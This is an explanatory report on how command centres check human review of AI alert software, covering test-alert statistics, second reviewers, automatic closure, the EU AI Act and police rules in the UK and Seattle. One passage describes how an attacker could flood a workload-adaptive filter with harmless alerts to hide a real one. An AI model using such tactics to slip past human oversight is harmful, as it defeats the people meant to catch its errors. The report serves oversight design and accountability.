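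A perfect score can still hide a substantial error rate. If reviewers miss a share m of the software's errors, and each test is independent, the chance that they catch all 60 of 60 test errors is

(1 − m)^60

With m at 5%, the chance is 4.6%, so reviewers who miss one error in 20 would still occasionally get a perfect score. The 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance exactly 5%:

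m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If reviewers miss nothing, dividing three by the number of tests approximates the upper limit on their miss rate. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of errors, a centre needs about 300 tests without a miss, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. A single miss among the 60 tests raises the upper limit to 7.7%. With two tests a shift and three shifts a day, a centre would collect 60 results in ten days and 300 in 50 days.

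These limits describe the team, not each member. If 12 operators share the 60 tests equally, each gets five, and someone who misses 20% of errors has a 33% chance of getting all five right. The limits also apply only to errors like those in the test, so a test using 60 bags that resemble guns doesn't measure how reviewers would handle a wrong face match.

### Dismissed alerts and agreement rates

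A centre can also have a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts, without seeing the first decision. This finds mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but it works poorly when real events are very rare. In the earlier video example, operators receive about 1,000 false alerts a day and 9.5 true ones. If 300 sampled dismissals are all correct, the share of wrong dismissals could still be 1%, or about ten a day, so the sample would not rule out that operators were dismissing every real incident.

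Sampling more heavily from dismissed alerts with high scores would find mistakes sooner. The centre must then adjust its estimate for the uneven sampling, and it should still examine some low-scoring alerts.

Managers often look at how frequently staff agree with the software, but a single agreement rate can't distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. Suppose that two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

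| | Agreed with the 950 right ones | Agreed with the 50 wrong ones | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 931 (98%) | 10 (20%) | 94% |
| Second reviewer | 893 (94%) | 47 (94%) | 94% |

The first reviewer catches 40 errors and the second catches three. The second also rejects more of the correct recommendations, so the software would do better without that reviewer. Test alerts make this comparison easier because the centre knows in advance which recommendations are wrong.

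Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when software fails, catching its errors, and working with it to get better results than either person or software would alone. A centre can use test alerts to check whether its staff catch the software's errors. To check the third aim, it must also measure how well the staff and the software each perform alone.

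### Staffing, rotation and training

Adding a second reviewer around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays, sickness and training raise that to five or more. A centre that can't afford to hire them could run the software for fewer hours or on fewer cameras, rather than leave alerts unread.

Rotation is a sensible precaution, though the best interval is uncertain. EU aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. Buser and colleagues tested longer periods in a four-month study at an international airport, published in 2023. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to 20. The share of test threats that screeners found stayed stable over time when the flow of bags was low or average. When the flow was high, screeners sped up and found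 a smaller share as time went on. Busy alert reviewers may likewise need breaks sooner than quiet ones, but we can't tell from X-ray screening what the interval in a camera room should be.

Training should include the software's actual failures, because students who had seen an aid fail were much better at catching its later mistakes than students who had only read a warning. New failures can appear whenever the vendor changes the software. In 2023, after regulators found that Tesla's cars did too little to keep drivers attentive, the company sent an update to two million cars with no training, only a written summary that drivers could ignore (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). A command centre can instead test each update on old alerts and show staff the new mistakes before the update goes live.

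Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users. They compare the US Army's practices with Patriot, which favoured the system, with the Navy's practices with Aegis, which favoured the human. They attribute the difference to training, doctrine and certification, but warn that accidents can still happen under stress even when an organisation handles all three well.

### Second reviewers and the power to stop

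A second reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false alerts and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If both must confirm an alert and their errors are independent, only 4% of false alerts get through, but the pair rejects almost 10% of true ones. If the second reviewer simply copies the first, the error rates stay at 20% and 5%, even though the centre pays for two people.

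The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision and, where possible, use different evidence, such as another camera or a call to the site.

In an emergency, a unit may have to leave before the second review is finished, so the centre must be able to call it back. At Kenwood, three officials cancelled the alert and armed officers still came. A reviewer who finds an error needs a direct line to the dispatcher, and the dispatcher needs an acknowledgement from every unit. The reviewer should be able to have a unit recalled without a manager's permission. If managers question every cancellation but never question a confirmation, staff will soon learn that confirming an alert is safer for them.

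### Sending fewer alerts to busy operators

Some designers want software to decide which alerts a person sees based on how busy they are. In *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) apply this idea to a submarine technician who handles weapons and monitors a network of nearly 1,000 devices.

The proposed software would estimate the technician's workload without body sensors. It would treat load as high if there were a torpedo in the water, more than 15 vessels nearby or at least three manoeuvres in an hour. It would separately estimate the network's exposure to attack, based mainly on its outside connections. The software would raise the threshold for showing low-value alerts when load is high and lower it when exposure is high. The technician would therefore see fewer alerts during torpedo evasion with no outside connection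 than during a quiet period of radio contact with shore.

For each alert, the software would choose one of four actions. It could handle and log the alert itself, prompt the technician to check the riskiest step in its reasoning, request a full check, or send the alert to specialists ashore if communications allowed.

Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly making the technician review some cases that the software could have handled, so that the technician doesn't simply approve whatever the software does. They say their central claim, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly, still needs testing.

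The design also gives an attacker a reason to keep the operator busy. The paper excludes some signals because an adversary could influence them, but it lists the number of alerts as an input for estimating the operator's capacity. A flood of harmless alerts might therefore help hide a real one. In a police control room, a staged disturbance at one station could help hide a real alert from another.

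### Closing alerts without a person

Many systems already close alerts that nobody has seen, as Microsoft's phishing agent normally does with emails it classifies as harmless. This can be reasonable when checking the alerts would cost more than the missed events, and it may be the only way to handle thousands of alerts a day. But if the system closes an alert by mistake, operators who never see it can't correct the error.

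A centre can control the risk by sending a random share of the closed alerts to people who don't know the software's verdict. If an agent closes 10,000 emails a month and reviewers find nothing malicious in a sample of 300, then by the earlier approximation up to 1% of the closed emails, or 100 a month, could still be malicious. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about ten a month. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every malicious email in the sample, but Bono's analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the AI had cleared.

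The acceptable number of misses depends on the damage they could do. Missing ten advertising emails hardly matters, but missing ten attempts to steal an administrator's password might. A centre should set a separate limit for each type of alert and stop automatic closure when a sample exceeds it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers, the companies that supply such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness alone did little to help people catch errors in the experiments.

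Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article requires a person to approve every output, so the act doesn't rule out automatic closure in general.

For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, Article 14 also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces are among the main users of the technology, so national lawmakers could remove the check where it would matter most. The act also doesn't require the two people to use different evidence, so both may rely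 on the same blurred image.

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how this would apply:

| Software | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
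| Marks urgent calls in a queue, while a person decides what to do | Yes |
| Recommends where to send firefighters as a wildfire spreads | Yes |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords without rating its urgency | No |
| Forecasts how a wildfire might spread, without deciding on a dispatch | No |

The first row closely matches the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software. A system stays on the list even when a dispatcher makes the decision. Wildfire cameras that only report smoke would probably not be on it, because the draft covers such warnings only when the system's purpose is to decide when or where to send help. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) dates the draft to 19 May 2026, with a consultation until 23 June.

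Many systems in a command centre fall outside these duties. Annex III doesn't list software that detects abandoned bags or crowding, so the French camera software would probably not count as high-risk. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Under its recitals, components used solely for cyber security should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which leaves out most software for sorting security alerts.

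In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the act and moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. This group could include a cardiac arrest detector if it legally counts as a medical device.

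The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the standards that providers can use to show compliance had been published, and it covers quality management. A centre buying software now therefore has to write its own tests of human review into the contract.

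### Police rules in the UK and Seattle

The EU has banned most real-time facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. The exceptions include finding missing people, preventing imminent threats to life and locating suspects in listed serious crimes, and police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. A London-style watchlist of people wanted for many kinds of offence would probably not qualify for an exception.

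British police have had much more freedom. When the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, forces relied on their common-law powers, within limits set by data-protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022, which leaves the decision to approach someone to an officer. British law paid more attention to whom the police looked for than to how well officers checked matches, and no statute required two people to verify them.

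An audit of Seattle's Real Time Crime Center found that important safeguards had never been put in writing. The center opened in 2025 and gives police live access to more than 500 cameras. New York University's Policing Project made 19 recommendations in November 2026, according to *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026). The most contested recommendation would require police to get a warrant, except in emergencies, before using the cameras to retrace someone's movements after an incident is over.

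The audit also covered software errors. Seattle police may not use facial recognition, but they can search video for objects and clothing. In one test, a search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt returned a pigeon. That mistake is harmless because it is obvious, but a result showing the wrong person in grey would be much harder to spot. The auditors also called for fixes to AI searches that the system did not log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). Without a log, nobody can later count how often officers acted on a wrong result.

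Gaitán (2026) reports in *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* that the auditors also proposed a public dashboard showing how police use the centre. The Policing Project said the city should adopt the recommendations if the centre continued to operate. The audit is advisory, and the cameras can run before the written rules exist. Mayor Katie Wilson decided to turn on cameras while the city spends several months working through the recommendations, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026).

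### Do these duties blame the wrong person?

Critics argue that a legal duty of human oversight can make operators responsible for errors they had no real chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that these policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software. He proposed that agencies be required to show in advance that their form of oversight works.

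The experiments give this argument considerable support. Warnings did little, pairs did no better than individuals, and people who opened all the right evidence still accepted wrong answers. There is also a risk that investigators will focus on the last person to handle the alert. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely a person followed the instructions.

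The main reply is that the AI Act puts its duties on organisations. An operator with 30 seconds, one camera and no power to cancel a dispatch does not have the support and authority that Article 26 requires, so the operator's failure could be evidence against the employer. Abolishing the duty would leave that operator with the same workload and a weaker claim to better conditions. This reply is persuasive about the law's text, but an employer could still discipline the operator. The reply also does not meet Green's main demand, because a centre can appoint trained people with full authority and never measure whether they catch anything.

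Operators can still be at fault. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) associate negligence with following an alert without looking at readily available evidence against it, but they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. One of their examples is Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of potential targets, which analysts sometimes approved within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

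Test alerts can help separate the two cases. Safety investigators sometimes ask whether similarly trained colleagues would have made the same mistake. A centre could find out by giving the same alert to other operators, with the same screen, time limit and competing work. If nearly all of them catch the error, the original operator may have been careless. If many accept it, as 18 of 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment, punishing one person will not prevent the next mistake.
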